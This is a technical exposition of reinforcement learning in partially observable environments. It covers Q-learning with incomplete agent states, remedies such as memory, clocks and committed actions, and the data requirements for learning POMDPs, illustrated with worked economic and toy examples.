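| courier | one bit: has it been to the depot? | yes |
| habits | past consumption, as one number | yes |
| long-term contract | promised utility | yes |
| cups served must equal cups ordered | the difference, a whole number without limit | yes |
| two-regime economy | the regime | no, only its probability |
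| examiner | the entire record | yes, but it never repeats |

Marcus Hutter's general reinforcement learning starts from this last case. It allows the environment to depend on the history in any way and does not assume that a short summary of that history exists. To make learning practical, Hutter proposed in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) that the agent search for a map Φ from histories to states that makes its experience look as much as possible like an MDP.

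A candidate map is good if it allows a short description of the sequence of states and rewards. Suppose the courier arrives at the office 1,000 times over many tasks and is paid half the time. If the state is only the position, recording which arrivals paid takes about 1,000 bits, one per arrival. If the state also records the visit to the depot, the rewards follow from the states and need almost no bits. The extra part of the state adds few bits, because it follows from the position and its own previous value. But if every history is its own state, no state recurs, so there are no regularities that could shorten the description.

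There are too many possible maps for a practical algorithm to search them all. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) restricts the search to context trees, which assign a state based on recent history and look further back in some situations than in others. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, point out that such methods cannot in general reach optimal performance in regular decision processes. If the courier waits in the hall for long enough, the state assigned by a tree of fixed depth no longer records the depot. Methods that choose among arbitrary candidate maps avoid this limit, but their guarantees require data in proportion to the number of candidates, which grows exponentially with the number of automaton states.

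## What Q-learning converges to when its state is incomplete

An agent can run Q-learning on any summary of its past, whether or not the summary has the Markov property. The estimates often converge, but the resulting policy may do badly. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows why with an example that has only two hidden states and two actions.

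### Two states that look alike

Both states produce the same observation, so the agent cannot tell them apart.

| Action | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | pays +1, moves to state 2 | pays −1, stays |
| B | pays −1, stays | pays +1, moves to state 1 |

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts in state 1. Alternating between A and B earns 1 every period, for a discounted total of 10. Always playing A earns 1 once and then loses 1 in every later period, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. Always playing B gives −10, and flipping a coin each period gives 0 on average. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 would also multiply the gap between 10 and −8 by 100. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's total payoff by an arbitrarily large amount.

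A Q-learning agent with no memory has only two table entries here, Q(A) and Q(B). Suppose it explores by playing A at random in 30 percent of periods. The state is always 2 after A and always 1 after B, wherever the agent was before. So the agent spends 70 percent of its time in state 1, and A pays 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while B pays −0.4. The estimates stop moving when

Q(A) = 0.4 + 0.9 × max[Q(A), Q(B)]

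Q(B) = −0.4 + 0.9 × max[Q(A), Q(B)]

The solution is Q(A) = 4 and Q(B) = 3.2. The agent therefore settles on always playing A and expects to earn 4, but this policy is worth −8. A did well during exploration only because the agent had usually played B immediately before.

| Share of A while exploring | Learned policy | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | always A | 8 | −8 |
| 30% | always A | 4 | −8 |
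| 50% | tie | 0 | −8 or −10 |
| 70% | always B | 4 | −10 |

A looks better the less often the agent tries it. More data will not correct the error, because the estimates in the table are the exact values to which Q-learning converges.

### The averaged decision problem

Singh and colleagues proved a general version of this result for agents that see only the current observation. Suppose the agent explores with a fixed random policy, and let ζ(s | z) be the long-run probability that the hidden state is s when the agent state is z. Q-learning then converges to the solution of

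Q(z, a) = r̄(z, a) + γ Σ P̄(z′ | z, a) maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)

r̄(z, a) = Σ ζ(s | z) r(s, a)

P̄(z′ | z, a) = Σ ζ(s | z) P(z′ | s, z, a)

The first sum runs over next agent states z′ and the other two over hidden states s. The first line is the Bellman equation of an MDP whose states are the agent states, with rewards and transition probabilities averaged over the hidden states. Q-learning solves this averaged MDP correctly, but the agent faces a different problem. In the averaged MDP, the hidden state is redrawn from ζ every period, regardless of what the agent did before. If A had a 70 percent chance of yielding a reward of +1 in every period, always playing A would be worth 4.

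When the agent sees the true state, ζ puts all its weight on that state, so the limit does not depend on how the agent explored. When the state is incomplete, both ζ and the policy that Q-learning finds generally depend on the exploration policy.

#### Convergence theorems

Two later theorems cover agents with any finite agent state, in environments that need not have a hidden Markov state at all. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, assume that

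- observations and actions form a stationary and ergodic process, so that long-run averages exist and do not depend on the starting point
- the probabilities of the next observation depend continuously on the past
- the agent explores with a fixed random policy based on its agent state, and every pair of agent state and action keeps occurring
- the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

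Under these conditions, the estimates converge with probability one. The proof splits each update into an ordinary Q-learning step in the averaged MDP, random noise, and a correction for the information in the full history that the agent state leaves out. The correction is nonzero in every period but averages to zero under the exploring policy, so in the long run the estimates move as if the averaged MDP were the true environment.

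Chandak and colleagues also bound the error in the values Q-learning converges to, for rewards between 0 and 1. If, for every history, the agent state predicts the next observation to within ε of the prediction from the full history, these values are within ε/(1 − γ)² of the best achievable ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 100ε. No policy can earn more than 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.1. In the look-alike example, ε is 0.7 if we count payoffs as observations, because the history determines the payoff with certainty while the agent state gives probabilities of 70% and 30%.

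Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, require only that the average cost and the frequencies of the next agent states converge for each pair of agent state and action, not that the process be stationary. They also require a step size of 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of visits to the pair. They object to bounds that depend on the worst history, such as those of Chandak and colleagues, because a filter that forgets its starting point usually does so only on average. Their own bound for agents that remember a window of observations averages over histories.

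They illustrate the theorem with a machine that a hidden disturbance can break. If the disturbance is present, the machine will be broken next period whatever the owner does. If it is absent, a working machine keeps working and a repair succeeds. The disturbance appears with probability 0.1 and, once present, persists with probability 0.6. A broken machine costs 1.5 per period, a repair costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.7. The owner explores by tossing a coin each period to decide whether to repair.

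If the agent state is the machine's current condition, Q-learning converges to repairing whenever the machine is broken, at a total discounted cost of about 1.66. If the state also includes last period's condition, it converges to waiting one period after a breakdown before repairing, and the cost falls to about 1.59. Waiting helps because a new breakdown means the disturbance was present a period ago, so an immediate repair has only a 40 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent after a one-period wait.

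Exploration distorts the estimates in this problem too, even though repairs don't affect the disturbance. While the owner decides by coin toss whether to repair, the machine is often broken just because nobody repaired it, and a repair would succeed in about 53 percent of the periods in which it is broken. Once the owner always repairs immediately, this share falls to 40 percent. The owner therefore overestimates how well the policy it adopts will do.

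Both theorems assume a fixed exploring policy, but many agents mostly follow their current estimates and explore only occasionally. In the look-alike example, such an agent might play A 95 percent of the time when it prefers A. It would then spend about 95 percent of its time in state 2, where A loses and B wins, so B would soon look better. After it switched to B, A would soon look better in the same way.

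### Why exploration is harmless in the two-regime economy

In the two-regime economy, the agent's choice affects neither the regime nor the interest rate. After a high rate, the economy is strong with probability 0.8, no matter how the agent explores. An agent that remembers only the latest rate therefore learns that investing pays 0.4 on average after a high rate and −1.4 after a low one. Because its choice doesn't affect the next rate either, expected future rewards add the same amount to the values of investing and holding.

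| Latest rate | Q(invest) | Q(hold) | True value of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 4.28 | 3.88 | 5.34 |
| low | 2.32 | 3.72 | 2.66 |

Q-learning finds the best policy for this agent state, which is to invest only when the rate is high. But it estimates that a high rate is worth only about 0.55 more than a low one, when the true difference is 2.68. This is because a high rate now only weakly predicts rates several quarters ahead in the averaged MDP, whereas the actual regime lasts ten quarters on average. These errors in the values do not affect the decision, because they are the same for both actions.

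This result depends on the exploring policy using only the agent state. Suppose the agent learns from the records of an investor who could see the regime and invested only in strong quarters. Every investment in the records paid +1, whether rates had been low or high. Q-learning would produce a policy of always investing and predict a value of 20 for it. The policy's actual value is −10, because always investing loses 0.5 per quarter on average.

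### Function approximation and soft maximums

The theorems so far assume that values are stored in a table, but most practical agents estimate them with a formula or a neural network. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, studies the simplest case, in which the estimated value is a weighted sum of known features of the agent state. He first considers policy evaluation, where the agent estimates the value of a fixed policy without trying to improve it. If the influence of the past fades quickly enough, the weights converge to the limit they would reach on data from the averaged MDP.

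Q-learning with features may fail to converge, as it may even when the agent sees the true state. Kara identifies three exceptions:

- the costs and transition probabilities of the averaged MDP are exactly linear in the features
- the exploring policy covers the features well enough compared with the policy that follows the estimates
- each feature marks one cell of a grid, which turns the method back into a table.

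Many practical algorithms also add a bonus for randomness, which replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a soft maximum:

τ log Σ exp( Q(z, a) / τ )

The sum runs over actions. The agent plays each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(z, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the policy is. In *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) prove that this version converges to the solution of the averaged MDP with the same bonus. In a test problem with four hidden states, 25 runs of 100,000 steps each ended close to the predicted values. But the limit depends on the exploring policy, and Sinha and colleagues cannot guarantee that the result is the best policy for the agent state.

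In the look-alike example, Q(A) exceeds Q(B) by 0.8 if the agent plays A in 30 percent of periods while exploring. With τ = 1, the learned policy plays A with probability 0.69 and is worth −0.92. With τ = 0.2, it plays A with probability 0.98 and is worth about −7.4.

Velicheti and colleagues, whose agent also chooses how to update its state, separate two reasons why a policy learned with a soft maximum can fall short. The first is the temperature τ, which reduces the return by at most τ log(number of actions)/(1 − γ), or about 1.4 with two actions, τ = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.95. The second is the agent state, and the loss it causes has no general bound. Their method therefore runs each learned policy in the real environment and measures what it earns before adjusting the update rule. In the look-alike example, this test would show that the policy earns −8, not the predicted 4.

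### Four remedies

The look-alike example has four kinds of remedy, which differ in what they require of the agent.

| Method | Learned policy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 30% A while exploring | always A | −8 |
| policy gradient, no memory | A with probability 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Q-learning with a clock | alternate | 10 or 8 |
| Q-learning that remembers its last action | alternate | 10 or 8 |

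Alternating is worth 10 if the agent starts with A and 8 if it starts with B, because B loses 1 in the first period.

#### Random policies

Ordinary Q-learning looks for a single best action, whereas the best policy without memory may have to be random. Let x be the probability of A minus the probability of B. The first payoff is x on average. In every later period the agent is in state 2 if it last played A and in state 1 if it last played B, so the average payoff is −x². The total is

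x + 9 × (−x²) = x(1 − 9x)

The best x is 1/18, so the agent should play A with probability 0.53, which is worth 0.03. Choosing by a fair coin is almost as good. Randomizing avoids the loss of 8 but still earns about 10 less than alternating.

Discounting causes a further difficulty for policies without memory. Singh and colleagues show that there may be no single policy that gives every observation its highest possible value, whereas an ordinary MDP has one that does so for every state. They therefore recommend judging policies by their average payoff per period.

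#### A clock

An agent that knows the date can vary its policy even if its observations never change. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, give the agent L Q-tables to use in turn. Each update takes the value of the next agent state from the next table. They prove that the tables converge to the solution of an averaged MDP that changes with the date in a cycle of length L.

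A clock helps the look-alike agent only if its exploration also follows a cycle. Suppose the agent has one table for even dates and one for odd dates, and explores by playing A 80 percent of the time on even dates and 20 percent on odd dates, starting at date 0. On even dates, A's average reward is 0.6. On odd dates the agent is in state 2 with probability 0.8, so B's average reward is also 0.6. The agent learns to alternate, predicts a value of 6 and earns 10. If it instead explores by playing A 30 percent of the time on every date, both tables converge to the same values and it again plays A forever.

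Exploration mattered just as much in an experiment with six hidden states and two observations. The best period-2 policy was worth 6.79, and Sinha and colleagues' algorithm reached 6.79, 1.06 and 0.53 with three exploring policies. Ordinary Q-learning reached 0, 1.06 and 2.63, where 2.63 was the best value for a fixed rule. So Q-learning with a clock can do worse than Q-learning without one if its exploring policy is poor. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied what makes a good exploring policy.

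A longer cycle is not always better either. In the row of coloured cells described earlier, where perfect play is worth 10, the best policies of each period are worth:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A policy of period 6 can repeat any policy of period 3 twice, so the best policy of period 6 is never worse than the best of period 3. A policy of period 4 generally cannot repeat one of period 3, so the best policy of period 4 may be worse. Longer cycles also take more data, because the agent updates each table only once per cycle.

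An agent that knows the date can sometimes do without a long memory. In the T-maze, a window has to cover the entire corridor, but Sinha and colleagues describe a policy that uses only the current observation and the date. The policy repeats every three periods and works for any corridor of even length. In the corridor, the agent takes two steps and then waits for one period. It sets off at once if the signal at the entrance means "up", and one period later if the signal means "down". It therefore reaches the junction at a different point in the cycle in each case, so the date determines which way it turns.

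Singh and colleagues considered policies that change over time but rejected them because keeping track of time requires memory, which an agent could use for something else.

#### Longer memory

In the look-alike example, the agent only needs to remember its last action. It is in state 2 if it last played A and in state 1 if it last played B, so the last action is a Markov state. Q-learning then finds the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying both actions, however it explores.

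Of the four remedies, only memory helps in the two-regime economy. The payoff from investing after a given run of rates does not depend on what the agent did earlier, so the agent gains nothing by randomising or following a clock.

#### Whole-trajectory returns

Q-learning estimates future payoffs from the table entry for the next agent state, and that entry averages over different situations. Singh and colleagues give an example with two observations that both lead, without any payoff, to a third. A payoff of 2 always follows after one of the two but not after the other. A method that looks only one step ahead gives both the same value, while a method that adds up the payoffs that actually followed each one can give them different values.

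Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, build a learning method on this idea. The agent follows a random policy and, for each observation and action, averages the payoffs that followed, relative to its overall average. It then slightly raises the probability of the action with the highest average. They prove that a small enough change of this kind increases the average payoff per period, even if the observations lack the Markov property. Policy gradient methods, which also learn from the total reward after each action, work for the same reason.

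If the look-alike agent plays A 30 percent of the time, A earns 0.4 on average in the current period and leaves the agent in state 2, where it earns another 0.4 on average in the next period. For B, both figures are −0.4. The agent therefore plays A more often, but A's advantage shrinks as it does and disappears at 50 percent. The method stops there, whereas Q-learning would have continued until the agent always played A. With discounting, a policy gradient stops at 53 percent.

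The method can also stop at a policy that is only locally best. Give the look-alike agent a clock, and let x be the probability of A minus the probability of B on even dates, and y the same difference on odd dates. The policy is worth

x(1 − 9y)

The best policy is x = 1 and y = −1, which is worth 10. At x = −1 and y = 1 the agent starts with B and alternates. This policy is worth 8, and any small change makes it worse. An agent that begins by playing B 75 percent of the time on even dates and A 75 percent of the time on odd dates will improve until its policy is worth 8 and stay there. To reach 10 by gradual changes, it would have to pass through a policy worth 0.

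*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to avoid such traps in every problem. It also reports that sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that looks several steps ahead, often performs very well despite this.

In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, the agent treats its last few observations and actions as the state, estimates the value of its current policy by looking one step ahead, adjusts the policy gradually and repeats. The error shrinks exponentially as this window gets longer. The guarantee covers a finite amount of data, but it requires every observation to bring any two beliefs closer together. The two-regime economy does not meet this condition, since a high rate moves beliefs of 0 and 0.1 further apart, to 0.31 and 0.47.

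### Committing to an action

Q-learning can sometimes find the best memoryless policy if the agent explores differently. In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) describe a corridor whose tiles all look the same. Walking right to the end earns a total reward of 0, while leaving on the left at the start earns −1. Ordinary Q-learning has to give every tile the same value, although their actual values are very different, and it made no progress even in very short corridors.

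Their algorithm, Committed Q-learning, chooses an action when the observation changes and repeats it until the observation changes again. The estimate for the corridor then reflects what happens when the agent enters it and keeps going, which is what the agent needs to know at the entrance. The algorithm quickly found the best policy.

The proof covers problems in which each hidden state always gives the same observation and every episode eventually ends. It also requires that the best policy not depend on where the agent enters a group of look-alike states. Earlier guarantees needed every state in such a group to have the same action values, a stricter condition that rules out the corridor.

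The theorem does not cover the look-alike example, where payoffs depend on the hidden state, but the idea still helps there. Suppose each run ends with probability 0.1 per period, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that plays A for an entire run earns −0.8 per period on average, so it correctly estimates the value of always playing A at −8. It would still have to choose randomly among its options to do better.

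## When hidden dynamics can be learned from data

An agent that does not know the probabilities in its POMDP can try to estimate them, compute beliefs from the estimates and plan with those beliefs. A moderate amount of experience is enough in some problems, but in others every method needs an enormous number of attempts, even with unlimited computing power.

### A lock that gives no feedback

Suppose a lock has two buttons, and an agent presses them twenty times per attempt. One sequence of presses opens the lock and gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0. The hidden state is "good" until the first wrong press and "bad" from then on. The display stays blank in both states until the last press.

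Each failed attempt rules out one of 1,048,576 sequences, so an agent that never repeats a sequence needs about half a million attempts on average. If the display turned red after a mistake, each failure would reveal one correct button, and the agent would open the lock within 21 attempts.

Learning theorists use this combination lock as their standard worst case. An agent that knew the probabilities could work out the right sequence immediately, unlike in the hard planning problems described earlier.

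### Weakly revealing observations

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, exclude such locks with a condition on the observation matrix, which lists the probability of each observation in each hidden state. In the two-regime economy it is

| | strong | weak |
|---|---|---|
| high rate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| low rate | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A POMDP is weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of this matrix is at least some α above 0. When there are at least as many observations as hidden states, the smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's length, so the condition means that the matrix never shrinks a vector to less than α times its original length.

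The matrix above leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged. It turns (1, −1), which is certainty of a strong economy minus certainty of a weak one, into (0.6, −0.6). The singular values are therefore 1 and 0.6, and α is 0.6. In the lock, both hidden states produce the same blank display, so (1, −1) becomes (0, 0) and α is 0. α is also 0 in the earlier example with four regimes and four observations, where two mixtures of regimes give the same observation probabilities.

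The condition is close to the γ-observability of Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, which measures distances by sums of absolute differences. Liu and colleagues prove that γ lies between α/√S and 4α√O, where S is the number of hidden states and O the number of observations. In the two-regime example, γ and α are both 0.6.

A small α makes learning slow. Suppose an agent knows the matrix and wants to estimate how often the economy is strong in the third quarter of an episode. If it sees a high rate in a fraction f of third quarters, its estimate is (f − 0.2)/0.6, so an error of 0.01 in f becomes an error of about 0.017. If the rate were high in 51 percent of strong quarters and 49 percent of weak ones, α would be 0.02 and the same error in f would become 0.5, which is 30 times as large. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so the agent would need 900 times as much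 data for the same accuracy.

#### A different meaning of "revealing"

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that verifies systems mathematically, Asadi and colleagues use "revealing" differently, for the POMDPs described earlier in which the agent occasionally sees the true state. The two-regime economy would be revealing in this sense if a statistical office announced the regime in 1 percent of quarters. Interest rates alone do not make it revealing, because no rate identifies the regime with certainty.

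This literature also studies planning with known probabilities rather than learning. A learner that saw only the office's announcements would have α = 0.01, so it could learn the dynamics, but slowly.

### When one observation is not enough

If a problem has more hidden states than observations, one observation cannot distinguish all mixtures of states, so Liu and colleagues apply the condition to sequences of m observations.

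Suppose an economy can be strong, in recession or in a slump. The interest rate is high with probability 0.8 if the economy is strong and 0.2 otherwise, so one rate cannot separate a recession from a slump. A strong economy enters a recession with probability 0.1. A recession gives way to a strong economy with probability 0.5 and to a slump with probability 0.1, and a slump eases into a recession with probability 0.1. The next two rates then have these probabilities:

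| Rates | strong now | recession now | slump now |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 0.592 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| high, low | 0.208 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| low, high | 0.148 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| low, low | 0.052 | 0.400 | 0.640 |

The smallest singular value of this table is about 0.22, so two rates are enough to satisfy the condition. If actions affect the hidden state, the table has a block for each sequence of actions, and Liu and colleagues show that one informative sequence can be enough.

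The learner has to find that sequence, so the amount of data in the guarantee grows with Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions. Some problems provably require at least Aᵐ⁻¹ attempts. The lock satisfies the condition once m covers all twenty presses, because the final reward separates "good" from "bad", but it is still just as hard to open.

An agent may also be able to measure the hidden state directly. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study a health program that can survey its users about how committed they are to being active, although frequent surveys may wear them out. They prove that an agent with a measuring action needs at most a polynomial amount of data, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent at the lock could check the state after every press, 21 attempts would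 again be enough.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood

Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of models that could still be true.

1. Start with every POMDP of the given size that is weakly revealing with the given α.
2. Find the model in the set that promises the highest reward under its best policy.
3. Follow that policy for one episode and record the actions and observations.
4. Calculate how probable each model makes all the data so far. Drop every model whose log-probability is more than β below that of the best-fitting one.
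5. Return to step 2.

For example, the two-regime model gives four high rates in a row a probability of 0.162. A model that treats each rate as a fair coin toss gives them 0.0625, so its log-probability is 0.95 lower. With β = 3, the coin-toss model would remain a candidate until the data were about 20 times as probable under the best-fitting model. The β in the theorem is much larger and grows with the number of unknown probabilities and the length of an episode.

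Choosing the most optimistic model takes care of exploration. If the reward it predicts is correct, the policy is optimal. If the prediction is too high, the observations will eventually not fit the model, and the algorithm will drop it. In the lock, this elimination is too slow to be practical, because each failure rules out only the model that led the algorithm to try the failed sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that elimination cannot be this slow when observations are weakly revealing. After k episodes, the total reward lost compared with the optimal policy is at most √k times a polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/α, so halving the average loss per episode takes about four times as many episodes.

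When the agent needs several observations, it follows the optimistic policy for the first h steps, then acts at random, and repeats this for different values of h. The random actions produce informative sequences but reduce the agent's reward.

#### How much data

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, report the best known guarantee for finding a policy within ε of the optimum. If one observation is enough and an episode pays at most 1 in total, the number of episodes, apart from constants and logarithms, is

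S²OA (1 + SA/O) H³ / (α²ε²)

where H is the length of an episode. For a problem the size of the two-regime economy, with H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 107 million episodes. An agent that sees the state needs far fewer. The rate that Steier (2025) gives in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* for that case is SAH³/ε² if each step pays at most 1. An error of 10 percent of the maximum is then ε = 2, and the formula gives 8,000 episodes.

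Some of this gap comes from loose proofs, but Chen and colleagues show that some of it is real. Their lower bound contains the same factor 1/(α²ε²), so no algorithm can avoid needing more data when observations are blurred. If the agent needs two or more observations to tell states apart, the data requirement grows at least as fast as S to the power 1.5, whereas it grows in proportion to S when the state is visible. In that case, the total loss over T episodes also grows at least as fast as T to the power 2/3 instead of √T, because the agent has to use some episodes to gather information. Over a million episodes, these rates give losses of 10,000 and 1,000, before other factors.

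### Methods that a computer can run

Optimistic maximum likelihood is impractical because step 2 searches all remaining models and solves a planning problem for each. If the probabilities can differ from step to step, a problem the size of the two-regime economy with 20 steps has 240 probabilities. Even with only two candidate values for each, there would be about 10⁷² models.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi avoid this search in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022). Like their planning algorithm, their learning algorithm treats a short window of recent observations as the state and takes quasi-polynomial time. It learns an approximate model of these windows and builds a collection of policies that together reach the situations that matter.

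#### Training with the hidden state visible

Learning can be easier if the hidden state is visible during training, as it is in a simulator. Expert distillation trains an expert that sees the state, then trains a student that cannot see it to imitate the expert. This can fail badly. In the tiger problem, an expert that sees the tiger opens the safe door immediately and never listens. A student that imitates the expert also never listens, so it opens doors at random and loses 45 on average.

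*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that distillation works with polynomial data and computing time if the history determines the hidden state, as it does for the courier that remembers its visit to the depot. For other problems, it analyses the asymmetric actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions from observations alone and another evaluates those actions during training using the hidden state. If the problem is γ-observable, a version of this method needs polynomial data and quasi-polynomial time.

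According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the theory of methods that use the hidden state during training is largely unexplored. The paper also reports that, on simulated robot tasks, distillation converged faster than reinforcement learning without the hidden state. An economist who simulates a model economy could use these methods too, because the simulation contains the whole distribution of wealth even if the simulated households see only prices.

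#### Learning from someone else's records

Sometimes the agent has to judge a policy from records of another agent's behaviour. *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) constructs two POMDPs with four actions and at most four hidden states per step. The policy being judged is worth 1/2 more in one than in the other, but the records look almost the same in both. The average evidence per record for telling them apart shrinks like 1/4ᴴ⁻¹ as the horizon H grows, which is about one in 270 billion for H = 20.

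The records cover every action, and short sequences of observations reveal the hidden states. But the recorded agent chose its actions based on its history, so a reset in the records erases the evidence that separates the two models. The policy under evaluation would preserve that evidence.

### Recovering the parameters

A learner may want the probabilities themselves, for example to plan for a new goal. In the two-regime economy, interest rates alone almost determine them. Suppose the learner knows that the regimes are mirror images, with a high rate having probability 0.5 + d in one and 0.5 − d in the other, and that each regime persists with probability q. The covariance between rates k quarters apart, counting a high rate as 1 and a low one as 0, is then

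d² (2q − 1)ᵏ

A long record gives covariances of 0.072 for k = 1 and 0.0576 for k = 2. Their ratio is 0.8, so q is 0.9. Dividing 0.072 by 0.8 gives d² = 0.09, so d is either 0.3 or −0.3. The data cannot determine which, because the sign depends only on which regime we call strong. The method needs a lot of data. After 1,000 quarters, or 250 years, each covariance still has a standard error of about 0.009, while the gap between them is only 0.0144.

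*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If a model fits a record of n observations almost as well as the true model, its probabilities differ from the true ones by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, once the hidden states are relabeled to match. The observations must be weakly revealing, and every hidden state and every action must keep recurring in the record. The theorem also requires that different mixtures of hidden states never lead to the same mixture after a transition. This last condition would fail if regimes persisted with probability 0.5. Rates would then look like fair coin tosses whether d was 0.3 or 0.1, even though a d of 0.3 would still give α = 0.6.

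When there are more hidden states than possible observations, Zhang and colleagues find problems in which recovery takes exponentially many observations, even though future observations distinguish the states. They exclude these cases by requiring past observations to be informative too. It remains unclear whether an agent needs accurate parameters to act well over an infinite horizon.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, start from a table of how often each past sequence precedes each future one. For single rates, the two-regime economy gives

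| | next rate high | next rate low |
|---|---|---|
| rate high | 0.322 | 0.178 |
| rate low | 0.178 | 0.322 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the table has rank 2. The rank stays at 2 for longer sequences, which shows that the economy has two hidden states. Shaw and colleagues recover the probabilities by decomposing such tables. If several states have the same observation probabilities for every action their method can use, it recovers only the transitions between groups of look-alike states. They also construct two POMDPs that have different transitions but can't be told apart by any sequence of actions and observations.

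### Can prices reveal a distribution of wealth?

An economy looks like a hard case because a single interest rate cannot satisfy the weakly revealing condition. Economies A and B had the same rate but different distributions of wealth.

Longer records help less than one might hope. Suppose we sort households into ten wealth groups and record the share in each group in steps of 10 percent. Even this crude description allows 92,378 different distributions. If the interest rate has 100 possible levels, a record of three rates has a million possible combinations, which is enough in principle to give each distribution its own record. For a histogram of 100,000 cells with two possible values each, the record would have to cover more than 15,000 periods. Even then, different distributions might lead to the same prices.

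But the weakly revealing condition is stronger than a household needs. If two distributions imply the same probabilities for all future prices, the household cannot tell them apart and has no reason to. A price-taker also cannot face the lock, because its actions don't affect the hidden state of the economy.

### The price-taker argument

Let ω be a record of everything outside the household's control over T quarters, including prices, economy-wide shocks and its own luck with income. In a general POMDP, the probability of a record depends on the agent's policy. For a price-taker, P(ω) is the same under every policy. If the household knows its budget constraint and its preferences, it can also calculate the payoff U(π, ω) that any policy π would have earned on that record. The value of the policy is

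V(π) = Σ P(ω) U(π, ω)

where the sum runs over all possible records. Averaging U(π, ω) over observed records therefore estimates V(π) for every policy at once, including policies that the household has never tried.

For example, suppose a household starts with wealth of 100, earns 50 a year and faces interest rates of 4 percent in the first year and 1 percent in the second. If it spends 50 each year, it ends with 105.04. Without trying it, the household can calculate that spending 70 a year would have left it with 64.84.

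This changes how the amount of data grows with the number of policies. If payoffs lie between 0 and B, a standard inequality bounds the errors for N policies after n independent records. With probability 1 − δ, all of them are below

B √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05 and a million policies, as many as the lock has sequences, fewer than 900 records bring every error below B/10. The lock takes half a million attempts because each attempt tests only one sequence.

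*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies problems whose state has two parts. The agent's actions affect one part, such as the stock in a warehouse, while the other, such as demand or prices, evolves by itself. The agent always takes the action that looks best on the data so far, with no exploration. Over K episodes of H steps each, its total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about H²|Ξ|√K, where |Ξ| is the number of possible states of the part it can't affect. This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or the number of states the agent can affect. In the paper's experiments, which included buying and selling from storage at changing prices, this agent did better than versions that explored.

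The household still has to learn about the outside world, as *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves with a problem that resembles the lock. The learner answers r yes-or-no questions at the start of each episode, and later draws from the outside world give noisy hints about the right answers. With r = 20 there are again about a million possible choices, but every hint is useful whatever the learner chose. The unavoidable loss grows like H√(rK), so it scales with the square root of 20 rather than with the million choices.

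#### The cost of a long memory

Liang and colleagues assume that the agent sees the outside state and leave hidden ones to future work. The averaging argument works without this assumption, but a policy may then depend on the whole price history, which makes N very large. With two possible rates, two actions and 20 quarters, there are 2,097,150 histories on which policies can differ, and the inequality requires about 73 million records. If the household considers only fixed rules that use the last three rates, N is 256 and 462 records are enough.

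Knowing something about the structure of the economy reduces the requirement in another way. Suppose the household's estimate of the probability of any set of records is off by at most ε. Its estimate of any policy's value is then off by at most Bε, however long the policy's memory, and the policy that looks best is at most 2Bε worse than the one that is best. For a given ε, maximum likelihood needs an amount of data roughly proportional to the number of unknown parameters. The two-regime economy has five, namely two transition probabilities, two probabilities of a high rate and one probability for the starting regime. This argument doesn't require a weakly revealing condition because the household only has to predict prices.

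### Limits of the argument

A household has only one history to learn from. A century of quarterly data contains 20 separate records of 20 quarters. With that many records, the inequality allows an error of 0.30B even for a single policy. A long record may also contain no financial crisis, in which case it gives little evidence of how a policy would do in one. Yang and colleagues use a solution method that relies on households knowing their own budgets and income risks, and they note that price expectations learned from experience may be wrong about rare events.

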